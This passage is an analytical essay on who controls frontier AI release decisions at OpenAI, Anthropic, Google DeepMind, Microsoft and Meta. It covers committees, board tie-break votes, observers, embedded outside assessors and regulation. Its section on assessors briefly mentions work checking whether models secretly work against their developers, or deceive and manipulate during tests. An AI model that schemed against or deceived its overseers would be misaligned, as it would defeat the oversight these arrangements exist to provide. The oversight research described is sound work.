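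OpenAI has since changed some of its procedures. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. In November, OpenAI described a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and then to release. These changes create earlier points at which a committee could intervene, but they will strengthen the SSC only if it receives the documents or takes part in the reviews.

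Christiano's appointment came after the campaign's report and partly addresses it. His expertise could help the committee spot a missing test or a weak argument, and he is a second director with no seat on the company's board. He is not a substitute for staff, especially as he also has a government job. Outside assessors have also begun work at OpenAI, under OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), their access appears much more restricted than Altman had promised.

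The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which produces evidence on catastrophic risks from models, in July 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied this and said the team remained. The head of that team sat on the original SSC in 2024. If OpenAI did spread the work among other teams, the committee might find it harder to identify who is responsible for a risk assessment.

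### How staff concerns reach the committee

Employees can give the SSC information that its briefings leave out. OpenAI promised the committee regular contact with the safety and security teams, but did not explain who would choose the teams' representatives. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, any employee can report a suspected violation, and OpenAI promises to track and investigate it. In the framework's passage on reporting violations, OpenAI does not promise that a report will reach the SSC. Employees can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with some limits for very sensitive information. An employee who knows about a test could notice if the summary omits it.

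In October 2026 three dismissed safety employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote directly to the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a body called the Mission Advisory Council. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argued that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns, and asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They deny having acted outside the mandates of their jobs, and their letter is only one side of that dispute. But even an unfounded fear of dismissal could stop employees from telling the committee what managers have left out.

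## Release decisions at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release that the company's managers want. At Anthropic, two managers normally decide whether to release a Claude model: the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the company's safety policy. The board has to approve a release only in special cases. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta also leave release decisions to internal councils or executives, and they have published less about how those people decide.

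### Two executives at Anthropic

Version 2 of Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, applied from October 2024 to February 2026. Under it, staff tested a new model and wrote a Capability Report. If the model needed stronger protections, they described these in a Safeguards Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether to go ahead. If they decided to, they first had to send their decision and the reports to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors, but they did not need the consent of either.

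Earlier in 2024, Anthropic said its board was ultimately responsible for approving the deployment of new frontier models. The policy it adopted that October gave the board the information but left the decision to the two executives.

Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's seven co-founders, became Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. Under version 2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the officer approved training and release decisions, interpreted the policy and received reports of violations. The same person therefore helped make release decisions and judged whether they followed the policy. If the officer and the chief executive both had to agree, either could stop a release, but the officer would have had to overrule the chief executive to block one he wanted. A co-founder can probably do that more easily than an ordinary employee.

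Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy completely in February. Under version 3, it publishes Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all its deployed models together. In April, it clarified that it may pause development even when the policy does not require it to.

### When the board and the Trust must approve

The February rewrite created a case in which approval from two executives is not enough. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the board and the Trust must both approve a decision to go ahead if it rests partly on marginal risk. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what already exists, for example because a competitor sells a similar model. GovAI presents this requirement as an extra commitment for special cases, so ordinary releases presumably still do not need approval from the board and the Trust.

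Suppose staff estimate that a new model would raise the yearly chance of some disaster by 0.5 percentage points if it were the only one of its kind, but by only 0.1 points given that a competitor's model is already on sale. If the two executives argue that 0.5 points is acceptable, they can decide alone. If they argue that Anthropic would be adding only 0.1 points, the board and the Trust must approve. Whoever writes the case for release therefore influences who must approve it. An executive who wanted to avoid the board would have a reason to call 0.5 points acceptable, even though that is the bolder claim.

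Requiring two approvals also makes deadlock more likely. The Trust has five seats, but one was empty in late October 2026, and four trustees can split two against two. If each trustee voted independently and was equally likely to vote either way, a tie would happen 37.5% of the time. A tie would presumably not count as approval. The executives could then delay the release or rewrite the argument so that it no longer relied on marginal risk.

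In *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported that it was not immediately clear from Anthropic's IPO prospectus who would decide whether to release a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told him he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board.

The board may have more influence through the policy than through individual releases. Under version 2, the board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Trust. Anthropic issued four versions between 24 February and 26 May 2026, and the last revised the danger threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Such a change can determine how strictly the company treats every later model, and the board can make it without discussing any particular model.

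### The chief executive's tie-break vote

If a release or a policy change does reach the board, Amodei may have more than one vote. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the blogger loops (2026), describes the company's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, as Anthropic amended it in September 2026. The board has seven seats, and the chief executive breaks ties if he is a director and has no conflict of interest. Delaware law allows a certificate to give some directors more voting power than others.

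Jay Kreps resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in late October. The vacancy left six directors instead of seven, so the board could tie even when every director voted. The table assumes that each director is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others.

| Directors voting | Chief executive's vote is decisive | Any other director's vote is decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Seven | 31.3% of the time | 31.3% of the time |
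| Six | 62.5% of the time | 25% of the time |

With six directors, the other five can vote in 32 ways, and in 20 of these they split three to two. Amodei decides the result in all 20. If he joins the three, they win four to two. If he joins the two, he ties the vote and then breaks the tie. The vacancy doubles his chance of being decisive and slightly reduces everyone else's. Even if the seat were filled, the effect would return whenever one other director was absent or recused, leaving six to vote.

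The rule would matter even more if directors voted in blocs. The Trust elected three of the six sitting directors: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. The other three are Amodei; his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president; and the investor Yasmin Razavi. If the Trust's three directors opposed a release and the other three supported it, Amodei's tie-break would approve it. If the Trust had filled the seventh seat with another opponent, the release would fail by four votes to three. The directors don't have to divide this way, but the Trust's power to elect a majority protects it most when they do.

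Directors appointed by the Trust have held a majority only briefly. Anthropic says they first gained it when the Trust appointed Narasimhan. Kreps's resignation brought them back down to half. The Trust fills the empty seat, and by leaving it open, it has kept it possible for a tie-break to decide a vote.

The exception for conflicts of interest would matter if the board voted on dismissing Amodei, because the tie-break would lapse. If he left the room, the Trust's three directors could outvote the other two. If he stayed without voting, Delaware's default rule would count him among the directors present, so three votes out of six would not be a majority.

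It is less clear whether he has a conflict over a release. Each co-founder owns about 240 million shares (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). At the public sale price, these were worth about $20 billion, though each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. A model that sells well could make the shares worth much more. But if owning shares counted as a conflict, other directors who own shares would have one too.

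loops expected Anthropic to amend the certificate again just before the sale closed. The tie-break is therefore well documented for September 2026, but it may not have survived unchanged.

### What the Trust can do about a release

The trustees do not sit on the board and have no vote on releases except in the marginal-risk cases. In other cases, they resemble non-voting participants with unusually good rights to information. Since April 2026 the policy has required Anthropic to brief the Trust regularly. The Trust can also request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it approves the reviewers.

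This lets the trustees have someone else check what managers report, a power the chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee does not get from his observer seat. However, an outside review takes time, and the policy does not give the Trust a general right to hold back a model until the review is done, so a review may finish after the release and improve only later decisions.

The Trust also has a right to advance notice of key board actions that may materially affect the business, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Two examples, according to loops, are the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and of a majority of the shares. Offering a model to customers on Anthropic's own servers is presumably not a transfer, so this right may not cover an ordinary release.

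If the trustees object to a release, their main power is to replace directors. This is a strong threat over a year, but it is a clumsy way to stop a launch that is days away, because the trustees would have to find new directors, who would then have to bring the release before the board and outvote the others.

The Trust also lacks full control over one of its four directors, the "designated" director. The board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the Trust's choice for that seat, or its removal of that director without cause, and send the decision to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites TechCrunch. The Trust is therefore guaranteed its own choice in only three of the seven seats, which is not a majority. Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, so a company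 executive can take part in blocking a director who would oversee her.

Daniela Amodei also chairs the board. A board's chair usually does much to set its agenda, so if the two executives did not want to bring a release to the directors, someone else would probably have to ask for the board to consider it. That would most likely be Hastings, the lead independent director, or a member of the board's safety and risk committee. KSL lists Narasimhan and Liddell as the committee's current members but does not mention the committee having power to halt a release. The Trust elected both, so it has an indirect way to raise a question, though it cannot tell them how to vote.

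The trustees must also understand the reports they receive. In October 2026 the trustees were Neil Shah, who works in global health; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. The trustees can choose outside reviewers, which helps them understand the reports, provided they know when to use this power.

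### What the share offering changed

Anthropic (2026) completed its public offering on 20 November, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. The offering changed who elects the three directors the Trust does not choose. Before it, common shareholders elected two of them and preferred shareholders elected one. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the October filing that contained the prospectus, a company owned by the seven co-founders has the deciding vote on all three. That company holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The Trust still elects the other four directors. Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November.

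Public shareholders therefore cannot replace a director who delays a profitable model. Lichtenberg reports one exception, which applies when no majority of the co-founders agrees on how to use the Class F share. Its votes then follow the split among the public's shares. If all seven co-founders vote for one side or the other, at least four will agree, but if one left, the remaining six could split three to three. The public would then choose the three directors whom the Trust does not elect, although it would still have no say on a release.

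The Class F share disappears once fewer than three co-founders have remained in the company for 90 days. According to KSL, the board will then divide into three groups of directors with three-year terms, so shareholders can replace only some directors in any year.

Investors can still pressure the company by selling their shares. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the offering to put increasing pressure on the company's unusual governance. Anthropic's directors have less formal protection from that pressure than OpenAI's. The S-1 requires them to balance stockholders' financial interests against the company's public benefit purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. An Anthropic director may therefore weigh a delay's cost to stockholders against safety, which OpenAI's company directors have promised not to do.

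Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic as long as they hold the Class F share, and that together with the employees they can overrule the Trust. This power probably makes little difference to releases month to month, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, both founders, already make most of the decisions. It matters more in a lasting dispute, when the Trust would want to change the board.

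### Councils and executives at the other three

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. Once a model reaches one, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. Under the February 2025 version, the model could go on general release only after an appropriate governance body found the safety case adequate.

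The framework named three bodies that might review Google's response when a model approached a critical level: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. In 2025 Shane Legg, a co-founder, led the first, and Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, co-chaired the second. The framework did not specify which council would review which case, so someone at Google could choose, much as the vice mayor of San Juan can sometimes choose which committee receives a measure.

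Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, also from February 2025, gives the release decision to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates. Staff send them the test results and a recommendation, in which they must argue that the protections have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the company can deploy the model securely. The executives therefore see a case for release rather than a neutral summary, though they are also responsible for checking that staff made a good-faith effort to find the model's real abilities. Because the executives can delegate the decision, it is hard for outsiders to tell how senior the person who approved a given model was.

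Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 bases release decisions largely on a model's risk rating. Meta would stop developing a model rated "critical" and hold back one rated "high" until it had reduced the risk, but could release one rated "moderate". Senior leaders review the assessment, but the framework does not identify them. Whoever can lower a model's rating from "high" to "moderate" can therefore remove the default against releasing it.

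The table compares the four developers. The entries for Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta describe the 2025 documents, which the companies may have replaced since.

| Developer | Who decides | Who brings the matter | Who may speak without a vote | What happens if nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, with the board and the Trust in marginal-risk cases | Staff, through reports on the model | No general rule, but the Trust receives briefings | Presumably no release |
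| Google DeepMind | An appropriate governance body | Staff, through a safety case | Not specified | No general release of a model at a critical level |
| Microsoft | Executive officers or their delegates | Staff, through a recommendation | Not specified | Presumably no release, since the executives must approve |
| Meta | Senior leaders | Research and product teams | Not specified | No release at a "high" rating, otherwise not specified |

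None of the three 2025 documents gives a quorum, a voting rule or a tie-break for these decisions. The councils might vote, seek consensus or advise a chair who decides alone, so the tie-break figures for Anthropic's board cannot be worked out for them. The documents' rules on what happens without a decision apply only to models that somebody has already judged dangerous. At Google DeepMind, for example, the framework does not require a safety case for a model that staff place just below a critical level, so the most important decision may be the one staff make before any council meets.

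## Whether non-voting seats improve or weaken accountability

Suppose a company releases a model that does serious harm. The people who shaped the decision may include an engineer who rated the model just below a danger threshold, an executive who wrote the recommendation and an observer who kept quiet at a board meeting. None of them voted. Three tests help to show whether they are accountable:

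- Can outsiders tell who shaped the decision?
- Did those people have to give reasons?
- Can anyone impose a consequence on them, such as a fine, dismissal or the loss of an election?

Voting members can also be hard to hold accountable. If five directors hear from two observers and three managers and then approve a release by three votes to two, the tally records the positions of only half of the ten people who took part. Directors can also vote without giving reasons, and there may be no one with the power to remove them.

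### Expertise, independence and shared responsibility

A non-voting seat lets a committee hear from the people who know most about a model without letting them decide in their own interest. If everyone on OpenAI's first Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had voted, the six who helped run the company could have outvoted the other three. Managers who only brief the committee can still share what they know.

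Their conflict of interest still remains and can affect the briefing. Vice Chancellor Lamb (2007), in *Valeant Pharmaceuticals International v. Adam Jerney*, described such a case at a drug company then called ICN. Its chief executive, Milan Panic, wanted large bonuses for himself and others when the company sold shares in a subsidiary. The general counsel attended every meeting that the three-member compensation committee held on the plan and acted as its secretary, although he stood to receive share options worth $2.3 million. The committee apparently did not know that its consultants had already advised management on the same plan. A draft of the consultants' report suggested cutting Panic's options from 5 million to 3 million. After one of the consultants met Panic, the final report supported 5 million.

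The opinion is unclear about whether the committee ever saw the lower figure. The committee's three members also stood to gain from the plan, so removing the general counsel's influence would not have made the process fair. But the case shows how much managers can influence a committee through its papers and advisers. The details came out only because of a lawsuit.

Independence is another argument for non-voting seats, and it applies to Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC but is only an observer on the company's board. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warned that even conscientious, well-informed directors would find it hard to keep their duties separate if they sat on both boards.

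Kolter's independence is incomplete because he helps run the OpenAI Foundation, which also gains if the company grows. The Foundation held 26% of the company's common shares after the restructuring, worth about $130 billion, and will receive more if the share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, or about 16.6% a year. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this would bias the SSC towards speed. Kolter would not receive the shares himself.

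The main argument against non-voting seats is that the people who hold them can influence a decision without taking a recorded position. An observer can persuade three directors to vote for a release, and the vote count will not show it. This is fairly easy to fix, since the minutes can record what an observer advised.

Extra participants can also weaken everyone's sense of responsibility. Suppose one careful reviewer would miss a dangerous flaw 20% of the time. Four equally careful reviewers working independently would all miss it only 0.16% of the time. But if each relies on the others and misses it 70% of the time, all four miss it 24% of the time, which is worse than one careful reviewer. The result may be worse still if all four read the same incomplete report. These figures are the same whether or not the reviewers can vote, although those without a vote may find it easier to assume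 that the problem is somebody else's. Giving each reviewer a named task helps, because it shows afterwards who should have caught the flaw.

### Observers in court

Investors tried to hold two board observers responsible after the collapse of Tibet Pharmaceuticals, the holding company for a manufacturer of traditional medicines. The company offered 3 million shares at $5.50 each in its initial public offering without disclosing that the manufacturer had defaulted on a government loan or that the Chinese government had frozen the manufacturer's assets. A bank then auctioned the assets, and the share price plummeted.

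The offering documents named Hayden Zou and L. McCarthy Downs as non-voting observers chosen by the investment bank that arranged the sale, and warned that the two "may nevertheless significantly influence the outcome" of matters before the board. Under section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, directors and people "performing similar functions" can be liable for errors and omissions in such documents, even without proof that they meant to deceive.

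In *Obasi Investment Ltd v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (2019), Judge Hardiman held for a two-to-one majority of a federal appeals court that the observers were not similar enough to directors. They could not vote, they were loyal to the investment bank rather than the shareholders, and their terms would end automatically, so shareholders could not vote them out. He compared them to a respected investment analyst, who may influence a board without being similar to a director.

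Judge Robert Cowen dissented, arguing that influence is a form of power and that a director may vote and lose while an observer gets the result they want. The observers also received the same pay as the independent directors.

Cowen's account of influence fits the evidence from the Federal Reserve, where regional bank presidents had about as much effect on decisions without a vote as with one. But the majority was deciding a narrower question under one section of one law, and looked only at how the offering documents described the two men. Hardiman pointed out that investors could still sue under other laws, including those against fraud. The ruling frees observers only from the near-automatic liability that gives directors a strong reason to check what a company tells investors.

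Kolter's seat differs from those of investors' observers in ways that matter for the third test. He holds it because he chairs the SSC, so he would lose it if he lost that office. As a director of the Foundation, he also owes legal duties that the attorneys general of California and Delaware can enforce, while an investor's observer has no comparable public duty. *Not For Private Gain* argues that the attorneys general could intervene if the committee failed, for commercial reasons, to halt a dangerous release.

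### Directors who stay away from the vote

A director has a vote but may choose not to use it. In the ICN case, director Jean-Francois Kurz voted to send the bonus plan to the compensation committee, missed the meeting that approved the bonuses, and kept his own bonus of $330,500. Lamb wrote that a director who takes no part in a decision is generally not liable for it, but that this can change if the director helped negotiate or structure the proposal. He also reasoned that a director who knowingly keeps a benefit from the deal and refuses to return it can share responsibility for the deal.

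He therefore counted Kurz among the twelve responsible directors, but only to work out what another director, Adam Jerney, owed. Jerney had voted for the plan and had to return his own $3 million bonus. Counting twelve directors instead of eleven reduced what he owed for the bonuses paid to other employees from about $755,000 to about $692,000.

Lamb cited a 1995 decision about Tri-Star Pictures, in which directors who stayed away from the meeting and did not vote escaped liability for the board's approval of a merger. Later rulings show the limits of that protection. In *Harris v. Junger* (2022), a director did not vote on a merger or attend the special committee's meetings about it, but the full board, including him, kept discussing it. According to the legal blogger Jenkins, the court found it reasonable to infer at that early stage of the case that he had been involved in the negotiations.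 It added that directors who negotiate a deal cannot protect themselves by deliberately missing the vote. Hunton's *For Directors in Delaware, Voting Abstention is Not Guaranteed Protection* makes the same point about company directors.

Delaware courts therefore look at what a director did before the vote. An observer who did the same things would not normally owe the company a director's duties, so the legal consequences could differ. But the difference may be small for model releases. These cases involved directors or controlling shareholders with a personal stake in the deal, and Delaware courts seldom second-guess informed directors without such a conflict. A director who voted in good faith for a release that turned out badly might, like an observer, face no legal penalty.

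### Microsoft's observer at OpenAI

Competition authorities can take an interest in an observer seat even when company law treats it as minor. In November 2023, after Sam Altman returned as OpenAI's chief executive, OpenAI gave Microsoft, its largest investor, a non-voting observer seat on its board. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, saying the new board had made enough progress that the role was no longer necessary.

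By then regulators in Britain, the European Union and the United States had looked into the partnership. The British regulator asked for comments in December 2023, shortly after OpenAI announced the seat. It concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control of its commercial policy, so the merger rules did not apply. The European Commission had also decided that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control.

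Regulators had larger reasons for concern than Microsoft's non-voting observer on OpenAI's board, including Microsoft's investment of billions of dollars and OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's computers. But even a non-voting observer hears a company's plans, which matters if the observer works for a competitor. In January 2025 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission argued in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the ban on competitors sharing a director can apply to observers too.

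The public knew that Microsoft had the seat, but neither company published what the observer said at meetings, so outsiders cannot tell whether the observer changed any decision in those roughly eight months. Regulators' scrutiny gave Microsoft an obvious reason to leave, but Microsoft did not say that was why it left.

### Assessors inside the companies

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside assessors access to their internal work. The assessors have no vote on releases but, unlike most board observers, they have some right to publish what they find. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some information could help malicious actors or competitors.

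| Assessor | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour during training | The first phase covers one training run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Check whether models secretly work against their developers | It cannot freely publish what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Review the company's own alignment tests | The pilot lasts six weeks |
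| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study the internal workings of models | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has six people at Anthropic with company laptops, office space and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their reports. It can require redactions only in categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built, according to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site that quotes the company. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was redacted.

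OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside the company for four months, with defined limits on access. The team can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo Research can report the refusal. OpenAI can also ask for redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

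Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a plan to study how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and manipulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues the programme falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down. OpenAI has rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods for assessors.

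These assessors do better than ordinary observers on the first two tests. They can show outsiders evidence that a company might have left out, and a public complaint about a redaction puts pressure on the company to explain itself. But the companies still control much of the agenda. For example, METR can choose what to look for within the training run OpenAI selected, but that phase doesn't cover problems in other runs.

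The assessors also cannot impose consequences. They depend on regulators, legislators or customers to act on what they publish, and redactions can make that difficult. METR estimated in a November report that Anthropic was improving its models on some tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British House of Commons, asked for the full report. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the missing information could help other developers move faster. He accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

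Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He asked to see the report in confidence and gave the company until 11 December. Sharing the report this way would avoid most of the risk of publishing it, and the committee could then question the company on evidence that the public cannot see.

### What California and the European Union require

Two sets of rules already cover some of these gaps. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, places its main duties on developers that build very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, while Meta refused.

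The table compares them with seven rules that would limit agenda control over releases.

| Rule | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed triggers for review | The company publishes its own danger thresholds | The company sets points for tests during development and assesses the model before release |
| Any member may add an item | No requirement | No requirement |
| No release without approval | The company must review its risk assessment when deciding, but needs no particular body's consent | The company may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable |
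| Papers direct from safety staff | Directors receive anonymous staff reports at least quarterly | People responsible for oversight must have access to information |
| Independent staff | The company must disclose its use of outside evaluators | Oversight needs adequate people and money, and outside evaluators normally test the model |
| Recorded abstentions with reasons | No requirement | No requirement |
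| Published decisions | A public report at release, including a summary of the risk assessment | A detailed report to the EU's AI Office, with a public summary where necessary |

Neither document requires a company to publish who voted for a release or who advised it. Both focus on the company's reasons and let it decide who inside must agree.

California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation. If a delay would cost the company $50 million, a fine of that size gives it little financial reason to wait, though it may still care about publicity. Fines under the AI Act for this kind of model can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

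### What each rule would prevent and cost

Fixed triggers would stop an executive from ruling that a model needs no review, which Mira Murati testified that Altman tried to do in 2023, but they also create work. If a company makes 40 releases a year and each full review takes ten hours, reviewing them all would take each member 400 hours, too much for part-time directors. Staff could screen all 40 and send the committee only those that meet a trigger. That might leave eight, which would take each member 80 hours. Whoever screens the releases has some power over the agenda, so the triggers should include facts that are hard to adjust, such as the amount of computing power used in training.

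Letting any member add an agenda item has little downside, because the majority can still reject the proposal. On a committee of five, requiring three members to request an item gives the majority control of the agenda and leaves the minority unprotected. One member's request should be enough, with a limit on repeated requests to prevent stalling. Extending the right to observers would help most when they learn something the voting members have not heard.

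If a model cannot be released without the committee's approval, managers cannot launch it while the committee waits for papers or lacks a quorum. However, a divided committee can also block a useful model or an urgent security fix. An exception for urgent fixes, with a review within a few days, would reduce this risk, though managers might be tempted to call too many things urgent. Members also need the right to amend proposals, since otherwise they may accept a weak plan to avoid a long delay.

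If safety staff sent papers directly to the committee, managers would find it harder to remove an awkward result. ICN's committee members would have seen that the consultants first suggested a smaller award if a rule had required every draft to go to them as well as to management. However, raw results can overwhelm part-time directors, and staff may soften their reports if they fear their managers. A short paper from the safety team, with management's reply attached, would probably work better than hundreds of pages of test data. SB 53's anonymous channel can reduce the fear of retaliation, but a quarterly report may arrive well after a launch.

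Independent staff would help directors notice what a paper put before them leaves out. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to give the SSC full-time staff and consulting experts. Even ten people at $500,000 each would cost $5 million a year, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size. But the staff would themselves control much of what reaches the committee, just as the AI Office prepares nearly everything that the EU's AI Board discusses. The committee should therefore be able to hire and dismiss them, and its members should still be able to speak to the company's safety teams.

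Recording members' reasons for abstaining would show whether they had a conflict of interest, doubted the evidence or had received the papers the night before. The last reason would also expose a problem with the agenda. Some members might vote with the majority to avoid having to explain themselves, and others might say less in meetings. The Federal Reserve addresses this by waiting about five years to publish its full transcripts. The delay encourages frankness, but it is long for AI, because a company may have replaced the model several times by then. The record should include advice from people without a vote, or it will miss much of the influence described here.

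Publishing decisions would let outsiders compare what a company said about a model with what happened later. A useful notice would give the question, the result, any conditions, the names of everyone who attended and the date the papers arrived. Some details could help attackers or competitors, but a company that can redact freely will be tempted to remove embarrassing ones too. Not For Private Gain expressed the hope that the attorneys general would require the SSC to document important decisions as it makes them. The attorneys general could then check the full record in confidence and compare it with the public notice.
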